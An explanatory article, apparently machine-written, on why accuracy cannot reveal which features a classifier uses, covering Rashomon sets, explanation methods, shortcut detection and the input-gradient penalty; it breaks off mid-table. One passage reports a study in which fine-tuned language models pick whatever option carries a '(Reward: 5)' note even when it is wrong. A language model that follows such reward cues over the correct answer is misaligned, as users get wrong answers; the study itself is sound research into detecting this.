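# Right for the right reasons: training classifiers to rely on intended features and choosing among equally accurate ones

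## Why accuracy cannot show which features a classifier uses

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "malignant" or "benign" to a photograph of a skin lesion, or "high risk" or "low risk" to a patient's record. Instead of writing its decision rule by hand, developers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the labels. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly they fit. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training moves the weights in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers then measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of examples it labels correctly in a held-out test set that was not used for training.

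Loss and accuracy depend only on a classifier's outputs, so a classifier can score well by using input features its makers never meant it to use. For example, a network that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds can do well using the background alone, because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The bird's shape is the intended feature, and the background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces spurious features to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as a bird's habitat, and others come from data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The loss does not discourage either kind, and networks tend to learn a spurious feature when it is simpler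 or less noisy than the intended one.

### The pneumonia case

An often-cited example comes from a mid-1990s hospital project, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes and revisits. The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the features. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) A rule-based system in the same project was less accurate but readable, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia.

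The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the model was meant to help decide which patients to admit, and hospitals relying on its low risk scores could have sent asthmatics home. A held-out test would not have caught this problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the rule made predictions about them more accurate too.

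The team rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without that feature, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned, perhaps that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received aggressive care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but anyone could see the rule's weight and change its sign.

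Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model adds up one readable curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. On 4,352 held-out patients it had the best AUC of the five methods they compared, about 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. It also contained the asthma pattern and two others that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they leave that to further investigation. The most accurate of the five models therefore had at least one dangerous term and probably three, which the researchers found by reading the curves.

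### Two conditions in one definition

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They call it right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what domain experts know about the problem. Domain experts, such as doctors, know the subject of the data but need not know any machine learning.

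A classifier can meet one of these two conditions without meeting the other. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into ranges that made clinical sense to them, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on the experts' ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC on the test set fell slightly, by about 0.01. The model trained on the raw numbers had jumps in risk near ages 67 and 86 that no doctor had put there. Retirement might explain the jump at 67, and a change in how doctors treat the very old might explain the one at 86, or the later jump may be an accident of the sample. A rule can thus predict well on new patients before any expert can vouch for it. Conversely, a classifier could rely on exactly the spots on a retina that a specialist would examine and still fail on pictures from an unfamiliar camera.

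Whether a rule generalises depends on the cases it is meant to cover. The asthma rule generalises well to new patients who get the same care, but it fails once hospitals use it to change that care.

### Rules that agree on the test set

Suppose one classifier uses the shape of the bird and another uses the background. When they give a picture the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ only because of pictures they label differently. If they disagree on 1% of the test pictures, their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. If they disagree on none, their accuracies are identical and would very likely stay identical on a test set a thousand times larger from the same source. Pictures of landbirds at the seaside would distinguish the two classifiers. A test set of such pictures, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, is called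 a shifted test set, but someone has to suspect that a classifier uses the background before they think of collecting one.

The same difficulty arises when developers tune a model's settings. They usually do this using a validation set, another held-out portion of the data, and Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy may be a poor guide when the validation data share the misleading pattern.

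D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. They distinguish this from what they call structural failure, in which the spurious feature carries information that the intended features lack, so a classifier must use it to get the best possible held-out score. They cite the pneumonia paper as an example. Another example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on facts that the image does not contain.

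This difference matters a great deal when correcting a classifier. In a structural failure, the correction will tend to lower the held-out score, so a developer who selects by that score will select the wrong model. In an underspecified pipeline, a classifier that uses the intended features may well be among the top scorers, and the correction may not lower the score at all, but the score does not show which of the top scorers uses those features.

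Models that perform about equally well on one group of people can differ widely on another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for a whole cluster, and each model used a different set of stand-ins. The models did about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on non-British subjects, and their ranking in one group barely predicted their ranking in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

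The linear models were designed to differ, but neural networks can differ without anyone intending it because training starts from random weights. The same researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten retinal classifiers that differed only in the seed for their final training stage also varied more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

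Those results reveal hidden differences between the networks but not the features behind them. An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closer to identifying such features. They trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Reliance on a known spurious feature therefore varied widely with the random seed, even though the test scores were nearly the same.

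### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001) had already named this phenomenon the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to the same incident tell very different stories about it. His first example was predicting a quantity from five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and often many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gave three such equations. Only variable 8 appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

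A linear model with two features, the example in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), is enough to see how this comes about. Its prediction is

y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂

If X₁ and X₂ are nearly equal throughout the data, only the sum of their weights, β₁ + β₂, matters to the prediction. Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 then fit about as well as 0.3 and 0.5, or as 0.8 and 0, which ignore X₂ altogether. The three models make different predictions on data where X₁ and X₂ are no longer nearly equal.

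Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn Breiman's observation into a definition. The Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here F is the set of all models of a given kind, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest average loss, and θ ≥ 0 is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of setting θ to 0.01 to stay within 1% of the best model's accuracy. It also defines a "true" Rashomon set, which uses expected loss over the distribution the data come from instead of average loss on a sample. Neither definition takes into account which features a model uses. More data from the same distribution would give a better estimate of which models belong to the true set, but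 two models in it with equal expected loss would both remain, whatever features each relied on.

Semenova and colleagues conclude that when many models are about equally accurate, some may well have properties that the loss does not measure, such as relying on features people trust.

It is less clear where large sets of equally accurate classifiers occur. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise in the outcomes produces them, and that they may be less marked in image recognition, where the image determines the label. The 50 ImageNet networks suggest that noise is not the only source. A photograph contains many cues to its label, so classifiers can use different rules even when the label is certain.

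### Fifty models for every task

The most systematic recent evidence on model choice comes from medical imaging. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) combined five tasks (abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays) with four network designs. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. To see which of the 50 they could tell apart by accuracy, they used 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give the range of true error rates compatible with the number of mistakes in a finite sample. They counted a model as worse than the best of its group only if the two intervals did not overlap.

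All but two of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable from the best in their group, although accuracies within a group differed by up to 16%. Validation accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, and models that did well on one set of images often did badly on the other. Even the model the researchers had used to tune the learning rate did not stand out from the other 49 in its group.

Sample size explains part of this. The breast ultrasound task had only 78 validation images, too few to distinguish a model with a 5% error rate from one with a 20% error rate. The retinal task had 10,832, and the indistinguishable models of one design had error rates between 2.0% and 2.6%. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping intervals are also a lenient criterion. They repeated the comparison with McNemar's test, which is based on whether two models err on the same images, and it separated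 many more of them. For one design on abdominal CT, only 12.2% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. "Equally valid" is too strong for that group. Still, in every combination the best model had at least one rival that neither method could distinguish from it.

Even when models have similar average accuracy, the choice between them would change some patients' results. The share of test images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

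These figures concern only predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates disagreement in predictions from what it calls decision-basis multiplicity, the extent to which near-optimal models rely on different input features. Lockfisch and colleagues did not measure decision-basis multiplicity, and agreement in predictions does not show which features the models use. Fifty classifiers that all used the same spurious feature could agree on every image. On the chest X-rays, groups of networks agreed on some wrong labels, which the researchers attribute to systematic biases that the networks share.

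Since accuracy is not enough, developers first need to test which features a classifier relies on, for instance by examining its input gradients, the derivatives of its output with respect to each input feature. If an expert can mark features that should not matter, developers can then correct the classifier by penalising the use of those features during training. Often, though, nobody knows in advance which features are the right ones. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed training several accurate classifiers that use different features and having a domain expert inspect them and choose.

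## Testing which features a trained classifier relies on

There are two ways to find out which features a trained classifier uses. A tester can compute an explanation, which scores how much each input feature mattered to a prediction, or change the input and see whether the prediction changes. An explanation covers every feature at once, including ones the tester has not thought about, but it can misidentify the features the classifier uses. Changing the input gives more direct evidence, but only about the feature the tester changed.

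### Reading an explanation

The simplest explanation is the input gradient. If p is the probability that a classifier gives a label, and the input has D features, the gradient's components are

∂p/∂x₁, ∂p/∂x₂, …, ∂p/∂x_D

The derivative of the predicted probability with respect to a feature is the rate at which the probability changes when that feature alone increases slightly and the classifier's weights stay fixed. If the derivative is far from zero, changing the feature would affect the prediction. For a picture, a tester can make a heatmap by colouring each pixel by the size of its derivative.

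The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can be small even for a feature that matters. Take a two-label classifier with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D. The derivative of p with respect to x_d is p(1 − p)w_d. This equals 0.25w_d when the classifier is undecided, at p = 0.5, but only about 0.001w_d at p = 0.999. The derivative is about 250 times smaller, although the feature's weight is the same. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be uninformatively small far from the boundary between labels, and that a score for a single pixel may mean little to a person.

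LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no derivatives. It makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting random words from a document, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. In the notation of Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

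Σ π(x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output on the altered copy x′, π(x′) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in g. The weights of g are the explanation.

Ross and colleagues compared LIME with input gradients on online discussion posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset, using a network that was 94% accurate at telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The two methods picked out largely the same words with similar weights. Both showed that the network associated "church" with Christianity, which makes sense, and "edu" with atheism, probably because of the writers' e-mail addresses. But the gradient was about 5,000 times faster, taking 0.00052 seconds per explanation compared with 2.59 seconds for LIME. LIME has to run the classifier once for every altered copy of a post, whereas a gradient takes about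 as much computation as one prediction. The timings are rough and come from a laptop, but the gap is large enough that only the gradient is practical for explaining a whole dataset repeatedly during training.

Input gradients and LIME disagreed on another dataset. Ross and colleagues joined the measurements of 100 iris flowers to those of 100 breast tumours, so that each example had four flower features and 30 tumour features, and either set could predict the label. Their network was 92% accurate on average. When they removed the four flower features from the test set, accuracy fell to 81%, so the network must have relied on them. The input gradients were large for the flower features, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even when the researchers varied how it altered the inputs. The removal test settled the disagreement, which a tester could not have done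 from the explanations alone. Ross and colleagues suggest that LIME works best when it can mask a few meaningful chunks, such as words, and that a table of continuous numbers may be a particularly bad case for it.

Explanations can also assign importance to a feature the classifier does not use. Tan and colleagues trained models, then added a feature to the test data that tracked the output, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every picture of one class. The models could not have learned this feature, yet LIME and other widely used methods gave it importance. Some of that importance may be real, since a network can react to a bright pixel that was absent from its training data. Their remedy, which checks whether importance scores stay stable when each feature changes a little, reduced their measure of the error by only 1.8% on average on synthetic data.

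### Changing the input

A tester can check whether a classifier relies on a particular feature by randomising it, which keeps the feature in the input but breaks its link with the label. Ross and colleagues did this with Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the shade of a grey patch indicates the digit during training. If the random values also appeared in training, unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy. The method only works if the tester can vary the feature separately from everything else, which is easy for a patch in a corner but hard for the texture of an animal's fur.

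Removing a feature is often simpler, but most classifiers need some value in its place, such as a zero, an average or a black square. If the replacement is unlike anything in the training data, as it may be, part of the fall in accuracy comes from the replacement rather than from the loss of the feature.

Real examples without the feature avoid that problem. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained a sound classifier on recordings of applause that all contained laughter, then tested it on applause with and without laughter. Its recall (here the average of its success rates on applause and on all other sounds) was 0.943 with laughter and 0.868 without. Recall fell further, from 0.847 to 0.579, for a classifier trained on liquid sounds accompanied by women's speech. It did not fall for one trained on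 dog sounds accompanied by clocks, so that classifier had not learned the shortcut.

Recordings with and without wind can differ in other ways, though. A classifier trained on birdsong with wind scored 0.889 on windy recordings and 0.713 on recordings without wind. A classifier trained on birdsong without wind also scored higher on the windy recordings, by 0.083, so perhaps half of the first classifier's drop occurred only because the windy recordings were easier.

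To isolate a feature, researchers show the classifier only that feature. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that on popular datasets models could predict the label from only one of the two sentences. The label describes how the sentences relate, so one sentence should not be enough. The models succeeded because the way people had written the examples contained clues to the label. This kind of test proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a classifier uses it when it sees both sentences.

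One can also add the feature to inputs that lack it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take images that a classifier does not assign to a certain class, add the cue that accompanied that class in training, and measure the share of predictions that switch to that class, which they call the spurious score. A score near 1 means that the cue alone can override the rest of the image.

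### UNMASK

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole process from suspecting that a text classifier relies on a feature to testing whether it does. They mainly study BERT and a later relative, RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference.

In the first stage, a language model reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur in them but that the task does not logically require. It must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence. A second language model compares the code with its description and sends back faulty rules for rewriting. All the later stages can reuse the code, and it always gives the same answer for the same input, whereas people could disagree about whether a sentence has a "negative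 tone".

The second stage searches for rules that are associated with a label. For example, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high in examples with the word "never" as in examples without it. A rule has to pass a significance test on one part of the data, with a correction for the number of rules tried, and pass again on a separate part.

The trained classifier may not use such a link even though it exists in the data. The system therefore checks the classifier's predictions on examples where the rule is true but the label it suggests is wrong, such as pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions. If the classifier predicts a contradiction more often for these pairs than for pairs without the word, the system then applies the causal test to the rule.

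For that test, the language model GPT-4o edits examples as little as possible to make the rule false while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. The system runs the rule to confirm that the feature is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the meaning is unchanged. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The system then compares the classifier's probability for the suspected label before and after the edit. If the probability drops on average by more than a small threshold, and the drop is statistically significant, the feature counts as one the classifier relies on.

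Ten features from MNLI reached the causal stage. They included words shared between the two sentences, which suggest that the first implies the second, and negation, which suggests a contradiction. Researchers already knew of both. The causal test confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three features linked to contradiction changed BERT's predictions but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's, although both models had learned from the same data. Neither classifier relied on one rule that an auditor who studied only the dataset would have ranked among the most worrying. The rule was true when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", and its odds ratio was 10.01, far above that of "never" alone.

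The system also found words that strongly predict whether a film review is positive, but the causal test confirmed none of the 13 such features it could examine. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are what the task is about. The classifier surely uses these words, but the edited review is still positive, so it can presumably reach the same prediction from the words that remain. The test therefore detects reliance on a feature only when the remaining text cannot make up for its loss.

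The last stage uses the confirmed rules to group the training examples by label and by whether the rule is true. When all the groups are the same size, the feature no longer predicts the label. Deep feature reweighting, for example, retrains only the network's last layer on these balanced groups. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of identities such as religions can act as shortcuts. BERT's accuracy on its worst combination of label and identity rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1% on the worst group.

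Retraining the last layer did not help with natural language inference. The best method for that task trained the classifier together with a shallow model given only the shortcut features. HANS is a test set in which words shared by the two sentences often point to the wrong answer, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. On HANS, the method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three training runs. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 4.1 points from 74.5%.

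The causal test helped more with diagnosis than with repair. On CivilComments, one of the ten features failed a stricter version of the test for BERT, and leaving it out raised worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The system cannot find shortcuts that cannot be written as rules, such as a topic or a style of writing. When several rules apply to one example, the edit usually removes them all at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each feature contributes.

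### When deleting the cue is not enough

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, show how much a deletion test can miss. They fine-tuned three open-weight language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice common-sense questions. During training, the note "(Reward: 5)" appeared next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to every other option. The training answer was always correct, so a model could succeed by working out the answer, following the note, or both.

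Without the notes, the models still answered 72–78% of the test questions correctly on average, within 1.7 to 8.3 percentage points of models trained on the same questions without notes. When "(Reward: 5)" appeared next to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of the questions, compared with 12–16% for models trained without notes. Models trained with the invented word "Florp" instead of "reward" followed it just as closely, so the effect did not depend on the word "reward". Telling two of the models to ignore the notes made almost no difference.

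The models would have looked ordinary to an auditor who only deleted the notes, because they could still answer the questions without them. Deleting a cue shows whether a classifier needs it. Moving the cue to a wrong option shows whether the classifier follows the cue or the right answer when the two conflict. Similarly, the 81% accuracy in the flower and tumour experiment shows how well the network did without the flower features, but gives little idea of how it would behave if those features pointed to the wrong label.

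The same caution applies when UNMASK fails to confirm a feature. If the cue points to the right answer in an example, a classifier that can also do the task without the cue may keep its prediction after the cue is deleted, even if it normally uses the cue. Deletion is more informative on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, but a dataset with a very reliable cue contains few of them.

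Deleting the cue did expose the problem on another task. Jia and Wu turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and varied how often the cue marked the correct option in training. Without the cue, models scored 81–87% if it had marked the correct option half the time in training, but only 32–41% if it had always done so. The researchers do not explain why these results differed from those on the common-sense questions, because the experiments also used different training settings. Models followed the cue far more often as it became more reliable in training, and the midpoint of this steep rise came when the cue was right in roughly 86–94% of training examples, depending on the model.

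The result also depends on how the cue is made uninformative. When the high reward appeared next to one option at random, the models trained with notes chose that option on at least 99% of questions, and their accuracy dropped to 22–26%. When it appeared next to every option, two of the models stayed at 80% and 74% accuracy, but the third fell to 37%. Jia and Wu recommend testing each visible field in four ways: removing it, or placing it on the right answer, on a wrong one or on all of them. The auditor should then report accuracy without the cue, accuracy with a misleading cue and how often the model follows the cue together.

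It is less certain how much of the habit came from the notes in training. One of the models was fine-tuned only on general instructions and was never trained on a marked question, yet it followed the misleading note 59.7% of the time. The models may already have had this tendency, which ordinary training on the questions suppresses and training with notes does not.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

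A tester can only move a cue they know about. Heatmaps seem to avoid this limit because they score every part of a picture, including parts no one suspects. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can reveal unsuspected cues. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. They used the spurious score to confirm that the faulty classifiers relied on the cue (a score above 0.85) and that the normal ones did not (below 0.1).

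Heatmaps from a faulty classifier highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but heatmaps from normal classifiers tended to highlight it too, which would raise a false alarm. Someone who did not suspect the tag might look only at pictures without it, and for those pictures the heatmaps showed no clear sign of a fault. The methods were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

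The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of three types of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who were warned, the median was 2 for those shown explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a classifier depends on concepts a person has defined beforehand, and at least 3 for every other group.

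Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how the study had measured explanations. When they tested its measure for known cues, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, where a perfect explanation scores 1. They proposed training a second classifier to tell from an explanation alone whether the model being explained relies on a cue. For each of three cues, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing. On pictures of simple shapes, the second classifier was right about 72–83% of heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. So the heatmaps contained information about the shortcut, often in a form that people could not see. But the second classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on the cue it was meant to detect, and an auditor facing an unknown shortcut has no such models to train on.

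Another approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), sorts the heatmaps of many pictures into clusters. Pictures that a classifier judges by a copyright tag, for example, can form a cluster of their own. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy with little data and very strong shortcuts, conditions they consider typical of medicine. It worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few pictures lacked the usual pairing of shortcut and label.

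More recent systems combine the search with an experiment. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model tools to generate and edit pictures and to read an image classifier's scores. The agent proposes an attribute the classifier may rely on, tests the proposal by editing pictures, and revises it. It then generates new pictures with and without the attribute and starts again if the scores do not differ as predicted. It usually stops after two to four rounds. According to the agent's reports, CLIP, a widely used image model, recognises teachers by their classroom surroundings, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody had planted those shortcuts or given the agent a list of candidates. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 130 models with known shortcuts,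 on which the agent did better with the revision step than without it. Each of those models combines an object detector with a separate detector for the shortcut, so their faults are probably more clear-cut than those a network learns in training.

A tester can sometimes notice a shortcut before identifying it. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) estimates how much a classifier that takes both a picture and a text relies on each for a given prediction. A planted mark in the picture raised the picture's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. At one warning threshold, the method flagged every case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but gave false alarms on 4.4% of clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The test sets were small, and the method would miss a shortcut that did not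 change the balance between picture and text.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how the concepts encoded inside an image network influence one another, and automatically picks out those that the network uses for a label but that rarely accompany the label in unbiased data. Its examples are the freight car and hummingbird classes of a network trained on ImageNet.

Bolaños and colleagues built a system that explains a sound classifier's decisions in words. It masks short stretches of a recording to find the moments that matter most to the classifier, then silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model extracts the themes that recur across 30 recordings of a class. The system keeps a theme if at least three of the six models support it. Of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned, it clearly named three: laughter, male speech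 and speaking. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to identify by listening. It did not list a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut. But for the applause classifier trained without laughter, it listed "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise" alongside applause. The researchers attribute the explosion to a misheard burst of clapping and the beep to music that cut off abruptly, while crowd noise was present in most of the clips. Someone who knows the recordings still has to decide which of these themes points to a fault in the classifier.

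## Penalising the gradient on features an expert marks as irrelevant

Suppose a test shows that a classifier relies on a feature it should ignore, and an expert can mark that feature in the training examples. Ross and colleagues proposed leaving the examples unchanged and adding a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the classifier's input gradient on the marked features. Training then lowers the loss partly by making the predictions less sensitive to those features.

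The expert's marks form an annotation mask, A, a table with a row for each of the N training examples and a column for each of the D features. The entry A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Each example has its own row, so the expert can mark different features in different examples. This matters for Decoy MNIST, the handwritten digits with a telltale grey patch, because the patch sits in a randomly chosen corner of each picture.

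### The loss

The complete loss is

L(θ, X, y, A) = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights and X for the inputs. There are K possible labels, and ŷ_nk is the probability the classifier gives to label k for example n. The number y_nk is 1 if k is the correct label for example n and 0 otherwise.

The first sum is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Since y_nk is zero for every wrong label, each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. This is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

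The middle term is the explanation penalty. For each example, it sums the log probabilities of all K labels, takes the derivative of that sum with respect to each feature, and adds up the squared derivatives for the marked features. An example whose mask row is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so the expert does not have to annotate every example. The number λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.

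The last term is weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's weights small. Ross and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001 in all their experiments.

Penalising gradients on irrelevant features is simpler than rewarding large gradients on the intended ones, because the right gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant feature should be, and in many models it should be small for examples far from the boundary between labels.

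They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, because even an expert's marks may be imprecise. With a finite λ₁, the classifier can still use a marked feature if doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. This helps if the expert marked a useful feature by mistake, but it also means the classifier can keep using a shortcut that carries information the intended features lack, like the surgeons' ink around suspicious skin lesions.

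Penalising the gradient has two advantages over blanking out the marked features. Developers do not have to choose a replacement value, which can itself distort predictions. They also need the mask only during training, so they do not have to find the grey patch in each new picture once the classifier is in use.

### An older penalty on every feature

Ross and colleagues took the idea of penalising input gradients from *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992). Drucker and Le Cun wanted small changes in an input to leave a network's outputs unchanged, so they added a term to the loss that depends on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Networks trained this way had smaller weights and did better on several test sets.

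Backpropagation calculates how the loss changes with each weight by working backwards through the network from its output. If the loss itself contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, training needs a second backward pass to find how that derivative changes with each weight, which is why Drucker and Le Cun's method is called double backpropagation. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), they worked out the formulas by hand, and Etmann writes in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) that they did so only for networks with one hidden layer. Software can now differentiate the whole loss automatically, which is how Ross and colleagues trained their networks.

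The older loss, double backpropagation, is almost a special case of the 2017 loss. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) points out that the two are the same if every entry of the mask is 1 and the penalty uses only the log probability of the predicted label, except that Drucker and Le Cun used squared error instead of cross-entropy. A mask of ones expresses a general preference for smooth functions, since it makes the classifier less sensitive to every feature. By marking only some features, an expert can use knowledge of the subject to specify which ones the classifier should not rely on. Other researchers had already used experts' marks in training, but their methods worked only for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, or for particular designs of text classifier.

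### What the penalty measures

It is not obvious why anyone would add up the log probabilities of all the labels. The derivative of the sum is easier to interpret when written in terms of logits, the scores z_1, …, z_K that a network computes for the labels before converting them into probabilities. The conversion is

ŷ_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

so the log probability of label k is

log ŷ_k = z_k − log Σ_j e^(z_j)

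Adding this up over all K labels gives

Σ_k log ŷ_k = Σ_k z_k − K log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The derivative of log Σ_j e^(z_j) with respect to feature d is the average of the logits' derivatives, weighted by the labels' probabilities, or Σ_k ŷ_k ∂z_k/∂x_d. The gradient inside the penalty is therefore

∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k = Σ_k (1 − K ŷ_k) ∂z_k/∂x_d

If the classifier is completely undecided, every label has probability 1/K, so every factor 1 − Kŷ_k is zero and the gradient vanishes, however strongly the logits depend on the feature. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, interpret the sum as, up to a constant factor, the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and a uniform distribution over the labels. It therefore measures how far the prediction is from complete uncertainty, and they call a penalty on its gradient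 "certainty sensitivity". The gradient is zero at complete uncertainty because this distance is at its minimum there.

With two labels, the expression reduces to (1 − 2p) ∂z/∂x_d, where p is the probability of one label and z is its logit minus the other's. The gradient of the probability itself is p(1 − p) ∂z/∂x_d. The two behave in opposite ways as the classifier becomes more certain:

| Probability p | Size of the factor in the penalised gradient, 1 − 2p | Factor in the probability gradient, p(1 − p) |
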